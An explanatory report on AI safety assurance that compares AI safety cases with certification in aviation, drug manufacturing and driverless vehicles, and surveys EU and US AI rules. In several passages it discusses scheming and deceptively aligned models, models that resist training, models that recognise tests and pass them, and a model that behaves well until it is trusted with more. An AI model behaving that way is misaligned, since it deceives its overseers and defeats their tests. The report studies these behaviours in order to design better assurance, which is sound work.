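### What evidence could settle the distribution?

With very small networks, researchers could sample the starting distribution directly. They would draw random weights until a network fit the training data, and repeat this many times. They would then train other networks to the same loss and compare how often the networks in each group had a stand-in for danger, such as underestimating one kind of harm. The ratio of the two rates would be an estimate of C_bad for that stand-in.

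Random weights almost never fit the data in a larger network, so Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics. They also propose searching for dangerous Predictors in the bands where training ends up. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. The search might miss them, though, so finding none wouldn't establish the claim. Even with perfect random sampling and a perfect test for danger, ruling out a share above one in a million in a single band would take about three million samples.

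They also propose testing whether the signals that guide training predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. If the signals do, C_bad could be large. Researchers could run this test today with stand-ins.

Assessing the scheming argument requires evidence about how much of the space of possible weights each kind of model occupies. Researchers have already built models that deliberately resist reinforcement learning. They could measure how far they can change such a model's weights before the behaviour disappears, then do the same for honest models with equal scores. If the schemers occupied much smaller regions, that would be evidence against the counting argument, though many more such regions might exist elsewhere.

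If a developer measured C_bad by training many full-size models, the developer would learn directly from those runs how rare dangerous models are and would not need the formula. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 yields a dangerous model would take about 30,000 runs, none of which produced one. The bound will be useful only if researchers can derive C_bad from theory, or show that it changes predictably with network size, so that they can estimate it for large networks from measurements on small ones.

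## How does a safety case combine evidence about the method and the model?

A developer may have some evidence about a training method and some about the model it produced, but neither is enough to justify using the model. Engineers in other dangerous industries combine such evidence in a *safety case*. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after their own disasters.

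### What goes into a safety case?

A *claim* is a statement that could be true or false, such as "this agent will not delete customers' records". *Evidence* is something people can inspect, such as test results, a proof or a training log. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones. Engineers often draw all three as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

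A safety case can easily leave out the argument that links its evidence to its claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add a *scope* (the system and conditions the case covers) and *objectives* (how safe the system has to be). In their illustrative sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

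They also require the main claim to be about outcomes, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer used the best available training method and ran every recommended test. The main claim normally concerns one system in one use, because that is what someone is deciding whether to deploy. Evidence about all the models a training method could produce supports lower-level claims about that system.

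Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent edit its payroll software for six months. A much simplified safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Main claim: this agent is very unlikely to sabotage the payroll software in the next six months** | The claims below | Instance-level |
| The training method rarely produces models that sabotage their work | Repeated small training runs, and an argument about what the training rewards | Class-level |
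| This model came from that method | Training records and a digital fingerprint of the weights | Link from method to model |
| This model doesn't sabotage its work in tests | Realistic tasks, and attempts by outside experts to provoke sabotage | Instance-level |
| Attempted sabotage would probably fail | Trials in which people try to get harmful edits past the monitor | Instance-level, for the whole system |
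| The case still applies | Controls that block changes to the model, its tools or its permissions until someone reviews the case | Link from tested system to current system |

The debate safety case has the same shape, with a theorem about all high-scoring models and separate evidence that this run produced one.

Developers can choose which rows to rely on most. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe *control arguments*, in which a developer tries to show that the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause as much harm as it could. These need little evidence about training. In *trustworthiness arguments*, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe and tries to show that it won't. Clymer and colleagues warn that these are hard to support, because tests can differ from real use and miss rare failures.

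### How do the two kinds of evidence combine?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that a passing model is dangerous = odds before the test × (share of dangerous models that pass ÷ share of safe models that pass)

Evidence about the training method sets the odds that a model is dangerous before it is tested, and the test result revises those odds. If every safe model and 10% of dangerous ones pass a test, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 0.1. When 1% of the method's models are dangerous, a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, as in the earlier example. When half are dangerous, a pass lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:10, which leaves a chance of about 9%, roughly 90 times higher than in the first case.

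| Share of the method's models that are dangerous | Chance that a model is dangerous after it passes one test | After it passes two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 25% (Carlsmith's estimate for scheming) | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The last column is usually too optimistic. A model that passes one test by recognising it as a test will probably recognise the next one too, in which case the second pass barely changes the odds.

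The test's 10% miss rate is as hard to establish as the starting figure. Researchers can deliberately train dangerous models and count how many pass the test, but these models may be easier to catch than ones that arise by accident.

Developers may also be unsure how good their method is. Suppose they think it equally likely that 1% or 50% of its models are dangerous. A model that passes then has a 3.3% chance of being dangerous. The pass is also evidence about the method, since 99% of its models would pass if 1% were dangerous, but only 55% would if 50% were. If ten separately trained models all pass, the chance that 50% of the method's models are dangerous falls from 50% to about 0.3%. An eleventh model that passes has only about a 0.11% chance of being dangerous. This calculation is valid only if the developer counts every run, including any that failed.

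Even a 0.01% chance that a model is dangerous is 1,000 times the yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. To meet that limit, the developer would need strong safeguards, or evidence that most dangerous models would never cause a disaster on that scale.

### Programs as draws from a population

Software engineers worked out much of this theory in the 1980s, when they were asking whether critical software would be safer if several teams each wrote a version of the same program and their outputs were combined by vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treated each version as a random draw from the programs that a population of programmers might write to one specification.

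For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on x. The average failure rate across the population is

E[θ(X)], with X drawn from the inputs in use

This is method risk under an older name, and a single program's failure rate is its model risk. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* represents the development method as a distribution S, which gives each possible program π a probability S(π) of being the one written.

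Eckhardt and Lee used the model to show why teams that work independently can still produce programs that fail together. Suppose 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the other 1% causes 10% of programs to fail. Two programs then both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, because the same inputs are difficult for every team. The average program fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, both would fail on only one in a million.

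Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that inputs and programs play interchangeable roles in this model. You can fix an input and draw programs, or fix a program and draw inputs. They also let the teams in the model use different development methods, which makes joint failures less likely. In theory, joint failures could even be rarer than if the programs failed independently.

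AI has made it easy to generate many programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The agents wrote 69 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and 48 versions passed 200 tests. On a million further inputs, those 48 failed 387 times on average. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average to 131 failures, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

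The same problem affects a safety case in which one model monitors another. If an agent attempts a harmful action in one task in 1,000 and its monitor misses 1% of harmful actions in general, more than one in 100,000 tasks could still end in harm. Two models with similar training may have similar blind spots, so the developer needs to test them together.

### When can you multiply the two figures?

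Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. Their example is a nuclear reactor with two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. Channel A is complex and almost certainly has faults, so engineers estimate its failure rate, p_A. Channel B is simple enough that it might be *perfect*, meaning that it will never have a critical failure however long it runs. Engineers estimate the probability that it isn't, p_B. Littlewood and Rushby interpret p_B as the chance that a program drawn from those the development process could produce would be imperfect. For known values of p_A and p_B, they prove that

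chance that both channels fail when needed ≤ p_A × p_B

Both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect. At worst, an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which emergency arises, so we can multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails in one emergency in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail in a given emergency is at most 1 in 100,000.

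Here p_A is an instance-level figure and p_B is a class-level one. In an AI system, A might be a language model that has learned not to make excessive payments, and B a short, formally verified program that blocks any payment above a limit. A second language model couldn't replace B, because nobody could plausibly claim it was perfect.

### Does a good process show that the product is good?

Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge an important objection to relying on process evidence. Good engineering practices improve software on average, but engineers rarely know by how much, and they generally know nothing about the practices' effect on a particular system, which could be much worse than average.

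Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a reply. They start from the observation that much assurance work consists of examining requirements, designs and code. This doesn't measure how often software fails, and by that stage engineers don't expect to find any faults. They argue that its value lies in raising confidence that the software has no serious faults at all. Let p be the probability that this is so, and let q be the chance of failure per use if the software is faulty. The chance of n uses without a failure is

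p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, so if p is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many times people use it. Without such a claim, a developer who wanted a 99% chance of a million uses without failure would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

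The second term covers the possibility the objection raises, that a good process has produced a faulty product this time. Failure-free use of that product is evidence against a high q. Rushby and colleagues propose extending confidence in steps. For a new aircraft, assurance work and test flights might justify six months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they help justify another six with a larger fleet.

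This is a good reply if there are good reasons for a high p. One possible reason is the record of earlier products from the same process. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, calculate how much confidence such a record justifies. In their simplest example, an assessor starts out 95% confident that at least 90% of the process's products are perfect, and 90% confident that at least 99% are. Each imperfect product fails once in 1,000 uses.

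| Earlier products, all without failures | Tests of each product | Remaining doubt that at least 90% are perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Testing the same ten products further adds almost nothing, because 10,000 tests of each would already have exposed nearly any imperfect one. Testing more products helps much more. If only 90% of a process's products are perfect, it has a 35% chance of producing ten perfect ones but a 0.5% chance of producing 50. Few developers have 50 comparable products, though. If imperfect products failed only once in a million uses, ten products with 10,000 clean tests each would barely reduce the doubt, from 5% to 4.96%.

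In a more general version of the model, a clean record can even increase the doubt, in one example from 5% to 5.7%. This happens when the assessor's starting beliefs are too vague to rule out a process that often makes imperfect products that fail too rarely for the tests to catch. Under the most pessimistic interpretation of those beliefs, seeing ten clean products makes such a process more likely.

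For a language model, "perfect" would have to mean something narrow, such as having no hidden aim to sabotage its work. A developer could try to use evidence about training to show that a model is perfect in this sense. But extending use in steps would be less reassuring than it is for aircraft, because the formula assumes that a faulty product has the same chance of failing on every use. A model waiting for a better opportunity could work faultlessly for six months, then cause harm once people trusted it with more.

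### What links the method to this model?

Evidence about a training method applies to a model only if that method produced it. The basic evidence for this is a training record that lists the code, data, settings and random seed, along with any restarts or changes engineers made during the run. Developers can also save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights taken at intervals during training.

A *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can show whether the model in use is the one that testers examined. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash, so if the hashes match, the two files are the same. Change controls should also cover the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model, because the system can become more dangerous even if the weights stay the same.

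A matching hash doesn't establish how the developer trained the model. For that, an auditor can use a statistical check:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the code, data, settings and seed, so that nobody can swap them later without detection.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and publishes their hashes.
3. Afterwards, the auditor picks some intervals at random, reruns the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results.

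The auditor reruns short intervals instead of the whole run because, as Chang and colleagues found, identical runs diverge. Even over a short interval, rounding differences force the auditor to accept a near match, which gives a dishonest developer some room to make small changes.

Sampling can also miss falsified intervals. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the auditor checks 100. If the developer falsified ten, the auditor has about a 65% chance of checking at least one of them. The chance falls to 10% if the developer falsified only one, and one interval might be enough to insert some harmful training data.

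A *zero-knowledge proof* could close this gap. It is a cryptographic proof that a computation followed stated rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the private data. A developer could use one to prove that every training step was correct while keeping the data and weights secret. However, producing the proof typically takes far more computation than the training it covers.

Both techniques show which method the developer ran, but not whether that method is safe. The proof would still be valid if someone had planted harmful examples in the data before the developer published the data's hash. An auditor also needs a separate record of every attempt, because a proof about one run doesn't show how many others the developer discarded.

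### Which evidence survives a fine-tune or a new version?

Fine-tuning changes the training method as well as the model, but some evidence carries over better than the rest:

| Evidence | After a fine-tune |
|---|---|
| Proofs and tests of particular weights | No longer apply directly |
| Guarantees from the network's structure | Still apply if the structure is the same |
| Guarantees from a proved filter around the model | Still apply if the filter is the same |
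| Measured performance of a monitor | Needs a new measurement, because the new model may fail in different ways |
| Evidence about the original training method | Covers the new model only if it included this kind of fine-tuning |
| Evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability | May still apply, if testers allowed a margin |

Clymer and colleagues show how to build in that margin. In their *inability arguments*, testers fine-tune the model to perform dangerous tasks and check that it still can't. If the testers are skilled, the result applies to many models that other people might fine-tune from the same weights, so it supports a claim about that class of models. It is weaker evidence about models made with methods the testers didn't try.

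Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses another kind of margin. It allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model and for some additional training, with a threshold set in relation to 10% of pre-training compute. Once the system exceeds these margins, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to how a model's behaviour will change, though it may be a reasonable guide to how much its abilities will grow. Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced misbehaviour with a small amount of advice data, and the insecure-code experiments showed that a narrow fine-tune can increase misbehaviour. A safety case that relies on the model's good behaviour therefore needs new tests even after a small fine-tune.

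When a developer replaces the whole model, the record of earlier versions still provides some evidence about the new one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish between estimating the reliability of a program's latest version from tests of that version alone and extending the trend of improvement across versions. The trend provides more data, but it may not continue if the team changes or adds new functions, and the latest fix could be an "unlucky" one that made the program worse. A new language model often combines a new pre-training run with new data and new abilities, so its developer has less reason to expect the trend to hold.

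Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that people seeking approval for critical systems often describe them as "proven in use" or "globally at least equivalent". A claim that a new model is at least as safe as the old one needs its own evidence, and an overall comparison could hide a decline in one important area. If that evidence is good, the old model's record can help set the starting probability that the new one is safe, which is then revised using results from new tests.

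### Do safety cases for frontier AI come too late?

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a finished system, but should guide its design from the start. One of the main frameworks they criticize, by Clymer and colleagues, focuses on deployment decisions and mentions only briefly that developers could adapt it to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions to reduce risk throughout its development, and not just because it didn't crash in tests.

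Their alternative begins with hazards, such as a model that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer first asks whether it can eliminate the hazard. The model's ability to help comes partly from pre-training data, which is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds other measures because that training is imperfect. Someone with formal responsibility decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case records the controls used during development, at deployment and afterwards.

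Researchers at the University of York have published guidance on applying this approach to machine learning. Habli and colleagues describe two parts of it. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers models built for a specific purpose. Developers who follow it justify their training data, test data and safety requirements. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the wider system.

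Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends treatments for sepsis in intensive care. One hazard is that it might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure when a patient's blood pressure is already high. The developers can penalise the model for this during training. The safety case then connects a clinical danger to a particular choice in the training method.

Bayes' rule supports part of the criticism, because if a safety case contains only tests of the finished model, its readers have to guess whether the method produces dangerous models 1% or 50% of the time. Early evidence is also more useful to the developer, who can still change the data or the objective. After months of training, the developer's main choices are to release the model, restrict it or start again, and commercial pressure will favour release.

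But the York approach works best when engineers know which design choices reduce a hazard, as they do when they decide what to penalise in the sepsis model. Nobody knows which choices would reliably prevent the other hazard in Feakins and colleagues' example, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. A long record of careful decisions about it might therefore do little to lower the probability that the model is dangerous. Tests of the finished model can at least catch some failures that the designers didn't foresee.

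The two sides are also closer than the criticism makes them seem. Buhl and colleagues note that some industries write a safety case before development begins and update it throughout the system's life. AISI's description of safety cases covers training as well as deployment.

Starting earlier doesn't guarantee a better safety case, either. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that little robust evidence shows that safety cases work, and that they can become mere paperwork. The official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger. A developer can reduce the danger by citing a design decision as evidence only when experiments have shown that it changes how models behave. A statement that the developer chose its data carefully would not meet that standard, but Kutasov and colleagues' comparison of training datasets would meet it for the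 behaviours they tested.

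## How do aviation, medicine and road transport divide the two kinds of assurance?

Regulators in older industries usually issue one approval for a process and another for what it produces. These approvals usually depend on each other.

| Approval | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Aircraft type certificate | A design |
| Production certificate | A factory's ability to build copies of that design |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft |
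| Drug process validation | A way of making a drug |
| Batch release | One lot of the drug |
| Change control plan for a medical AI device | Future versions, within stated limits |
| Safety management certificate for automated driving | A manufacturer's organisation |
| Type approval for automated driving | All vehicles of one type |

### Approving the design, the factory and the aircraft

A type certificate is an aviation authority's statement that a design meets the applicable safety requirements. As GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* explains, it doesn't authorise anyone to operate an aircraft. It applies to the *type design*, a set of documents that includes the drawings and specifications. In the United States, these documents must also define the materials and manufacturing processes and include anything else inspectors need to judge later aircraft by comparison.

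An aviation production certificate is a class-level claim about everything a factory will build. Under the American statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one when it finds that duplicates of an approved product will conform to the type certificate. The agency must inspect a duplicate and may require tests of it.

Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. US federal regulations (eCFR) require the aircraft to conform to its approved design and be in a condition for safe operation. The second requirement matters because aircraft wear out.

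According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency has to inspect every aircraft that a manufacturer builds with only a type certificate, and it normally stops doing this after six months. A manufacturer with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate for a new aircraft without showing anything more, although the FAA may still inspect it. The FAA therefore relies on confidence in the factory in place of much of its checking of individual aircraft.

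Design faults and manufacturing faults need different remedies. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the whole type because flight-control software in the design had contributed to both crashes. In January 2024, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because factory workers hadn't refitted four bolts. The design included the bolts, so the remedy was to inspect other aircraft and correct the factory's work.

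### Why do drug makers rely on the process?

Drug regulators distinguish between a manufacturing process and a *lot*, the quantity a factory makes in one go. *Process validation* means showing that a process will reliably produce an acceptable drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for finished medicines, and prefers evidence collected from the process's development through commercial production. *Batch release* is the decision to let one lot leave the factory, after the maker tests samples from it against a written specification.

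Batch tests can miss contamination. If 1% of the bottles in a large lot of intravenous fluid are contaminated, a laboratory that tests 20 bottles has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. Testing 299 bottles would give a 95% chance of finding some contamination, but a sterility test uses up the bottle, so testing the whole lot would leave none to sell.

GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012) traces the modern emphasis on the manufacturing process to contamination problems with large bottles of injectable fluid in the 1970s. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry*, a 2008 draft of its process validation advice, states that inspection and testing alone can't adequately assure quality. The final version, *Process Validation* (2011), covers both conventional and biological drugs.

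Makers of biological drugs depend on the process even more. Aspirin is a small molecule whose structure a chemist can confirm. An antibody drug comes from living cells, which produce a mixture of very large, slightly different molecules. Chemists can't fully describe this mixture with laboratory tests, and a change in temperature or in the cells' nutrients may alter it in ways the tests don't detect. Manufacturers therefore control the process tightly and treat any change to it as a possible change to the drug.

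The manufacturing process also connects a clinical trial to the medicine that patients receive later. People in the trial took particular lots, and later patients take different ones. The trial is good evidence about a new lot only if the factory makes it in essentially the same way as the trial lots.

### Deming's distinction

The statistician W. Edwards Deming described this difference in general terms in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975). He called a study *enumerative* if people will act on the material studied, and *analytic* if they will act on the process that produced it, to improve future output. Sampling a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is enumerative, while comparing two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant next year is analytic.

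The two kinds differ in what a complete examination would establish. If the buyer could assay the whole shipload, he would know its worth, apart from measurement error, but an agronomist who weighed every grain from the trial still wouldn't know next year's yield, because the weather will be different.

Everyday claims often blur the two kinds of assurance. Deming asks what "50 per cent wool" means on a blanket's label. It could mean that this blanket is half wool, or that a month's production is half wool on average. Describing an AI system as "99% safe" is ambiguous in the same way.

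According to Deming, statisticians can make the sampling error in an enumerative study as small as they like by taking a larger sample. But he concluded that nobody can calculate the risk of making the wrong decision in an analytic study, because the conditions that matter lie in the future and nobody has data from them. A large airline once wrote to Deming that nine of its new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. He objected that past tests couldn't cover all future conditions. From then on he required engineers to state in advance the range of stresses they would test, and to explain that the results would be valid only within that range.

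Training runs that yielded safe models, however many there are, therefore support a claim about further runs only if those come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Next year's run will probably use newer text, different chips and a larger model. For Deming, only knowledge of the subject can justify applying the earlier results to such a run. In AI, that means knowing which changes affect how training turns out.

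Claims about a single model have a milder form of the problem. Testers have the model's weights but not the questions it will be asked next year, so a failure rate measured on this year's questions is partly a forecast. A proof that covers every possible input doesn't need that forecast.

Deming also advised that when comparing two treatments, it can be wise to start with very different climates, or with the most and least severe cases of a disease, instead of a representative sample. Similarly, we might learn more about next year's model from a few training runs with deliberately varied data and model sizes than from hundreds that differ only in their random seeds.

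### Approving versions that don't exist yet

A company that wants to retrain an approved medical AI device may have to apply to the FDA again. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency approve a limited set of future versions along with the first one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what such a plan should contain, and Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises its three parts. For software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, they might be:

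1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the software on images from two more makes of scanner.
2. The method for developing, testing and installing them. A new version might have to find at least 90% of the strokes in a fresh set of scans.
3. An assessment of their effects. Retraining might improve results on the new scanners but worsen them on the old ones, so the maker would have to explain how the tests would reveal this.

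The maker can then release a new version without another application, provided the version stays within the plan and passes the tests. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the plans are available in all three of the FDA's main routes to market, but that some changes still require a new submission. For example, the stroke plan wouldn't cover software that began looking for tumours as well, because that would be a new purpose.

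Plans are optional, and the guidance isn't binding. FDA staff presented a final version in a January 2025 webinar, and the agency issued the current edition that August. That edition was still in place in February 2026.

When the FDA approves a plan, it makes a class-level decision about models that nobody has trained yet. It can do this because the maker may release only retrained models that pass the plan's tests, just as the compiler releases only code its validator accepts. The agency has to trust the tests and the maker's promise to follow them, but it doesn't have to believe that retraining always works. A maker who keeps retraining until a version passes would weaken the tests here too, unless the plan accounts for repeated attempts.

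If each version is compared only with the one before and is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse, ten updates could make the software ten points worse without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum, such as detecting 90% of strokes, prevents this decline.

### How do the new rules for driverless vehicles combine the two?

In June 2026 a United Nations forum voted for the first global rules on automated driving, and CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that all the major car markets supported them. The rules have two versions, one of which is for countries where authorities approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, as in the European Union. The other also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The type-approval version will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of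 the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026).

The rules combine evidence about the manufacturer with evidence about the vehicle. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited *safety management system* (procedures for controlling risk throughout a driving system's life) and show that their test environments are credible. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft also requires them to submit a safety case, monitor their vehicles in use and report safety-relevant incidents. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

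The EU has had a similar scheme since 2022. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), approval works roughly as follows:

1. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.
2. The manufacturer argues, with evidence, that the vehicle type would be no riskier than human drivers, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.
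3. The authority spot-checks the argument, tests the vehicle on a track and in real driving conditions, and introduces faults to see how it responds.
4. After approval, the manufacturer collects data from vehicles in use and reports safety-relevant incidents.

A manufacturer needs a valid management certificate to get a vehicle type approved. If the manufacturer loses the certificate, the authority may withdraw existing approvals. A software identification number links each approval to the relevant software. The audit provides class-level evidence about an organisation, while the tests examine the particular driving system that the vehicles will use.

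A flexible safety case leaves a lot to judgement. Sidley notes that the UN draft requires that an automated system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no numerical performance requirements. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions.

California's rules for autonomous vehicles do include some numerical requirements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised the rules in April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that manufacturers must submit a safety case and complete at least 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. The department can also restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations and speeds, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations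 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

These distances can rule out only a very dangerous system. After 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that such crashes happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so showing that a system is at least as safe would take about 240 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 30,000 miles a year, would need more than five years to cover that distance.

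The manufacturer would probably update the software many times in those five years. No single version is likely to drive far enough for its record to show that it is safe, so part of the safety case has to depend on how the manufacturer develops and checks each update. This is a good reason to audit the organisation as well as the vehicle.

Assurance can rely more on evidence about one system when the task is simple and mistakes do less harm. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began lifting the EU's limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. The required tests include stopping for a small obstacle behind a bend or just past the bottom of a ramp.

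Other countries are adapting the UN approach. GlobalAutoRegs' minutes mention a Chinese regulation based on the global draft, with more detailed requirements. The United States had no federal equivalent as of March 2026, according to Sidley. However, an October outline from the US road-safety regulator lists safety management and safety cases as possible chapters (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### Is a trained model more like an aircraft or a design?

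Inspectors can't check a trained model against its training method the way they can check an aircraft against its design. They can compare an aircraft with its drawings and see that a bolt is missing. A model's developer specifies the code, data and objective, but no document states what the weights should be. An auditor can confirm that the developer followed the training method exactly, and the model might still be dangerous. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, changing only the random seed was sometimes enough to produce a misaligned model.

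Copying a model, however, is much easier to check than building an aircraft. Unlike aircraft, copies of a model's weights are identical, and anyone can confirm this by comparing their hashes. But people use the copies differently. One company might connect its copy to a payroll system, while another uses the same model only to summarise public web pages. An equivalent of the airworthiness certificate would therefore have to cover each deployment, including the model's tools and permissions.

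A finished model is more like an aircraft design than an individual aircraft, because one assessment of the weights covers every copy. A fault in the weights also affects every copy. It is comparable to the flaw in the 737 MAX's flight-control software, which was part of the design, rather than to the missing bolts, which were an error in assembling one aircraft.

In this analogy, the training method corresponds to the organisation that designed the aircraft. European aviation rules generally require an applicant for a type certificate to have an approved design organisation, but the authority still examines the design. By the same reasoning, approving a training method could reduce the number of checks a model needs, but it shouldn't replace them.

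For a developer that retrains often, biological drugs are a closer comparison, because each new model is like a new lot of a drug, and tests can't fully characterize either. But drug manufacturers try to make every lot the same and may produce hundreds by one process. AI developers want each new model to be better than the last, and they rarely repeat a full-scale run without changing the method.

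The FDA's change control plans avoid this problem by limiting changes to a stated medical purpose, for which doctors can usually establish the right answers. The developer of a general-purpose assistant would find such a plan much harder to write, because nobody can list all of the assistant's uses or agree on a right answer for each.

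## What do AI laws ask developers to show?

AI laws in the European Union and the United States require evidence about a company's process, a particular model or system, or both. None yet requires developers to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model, though a bill in the US Congress would.

| Rule | What it judges | Evidence | When it is due | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
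| EU Code of Practice: framework | The company's process | A plan for managing risk | At least two weeks before release, then yearly reviews | The company; the EU's AI Office gets a copy |
| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | A model and its main versions | Test results and a justification for release | Normally by release, and again after important changes | The company, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office gets a copy |
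| EU high-risk rules: internal control | The company's process and one AI system | Quality procedures and technical documents | Before sale | The company |
| EU high-risk rules: outside assessment | The company's process and one AI system | Quality procedures and technical documents | Before sale, with later surveillance of the process | An independent body |
| California, New York and Illinois: framework | The company's process | A published plan for managing catastrophic risks | Reviewed yearly in Illinois | State officials enforce |
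| California, New York and Illinois: transparency report | A new or substantially modified model | A public report | By deployment | State officials enforce |
| Illinois: audit | Whether the company follows its framework | An auditor's report | Yearly from 2028 | An independent auditor |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | An advanced model | Evaluations | Before release | A federal regulator |

### When does EU law treat two models as one?

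The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, since August 2025. The heaviest duties concern models with *systemic risk*, which are capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to estimate the total training computation before the main training run begins, so the notice can be due before the model exists. In the notice, the company has to state how much computation the training will use and how it worked this out, but this information is not evidence that the model is safe.

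The guidelines also explain what counts as one model. A model starts with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and anything the same company later develops from that run is still the same model, before or after release. So an EU "model" is a family of versions. Repeating the pre-training with a new random seed would produce a new model, even if nothing else changed. A fine-tuned version that behaved very differently would still be the same model, although the company would have to keep assessing its risks.

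Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations.

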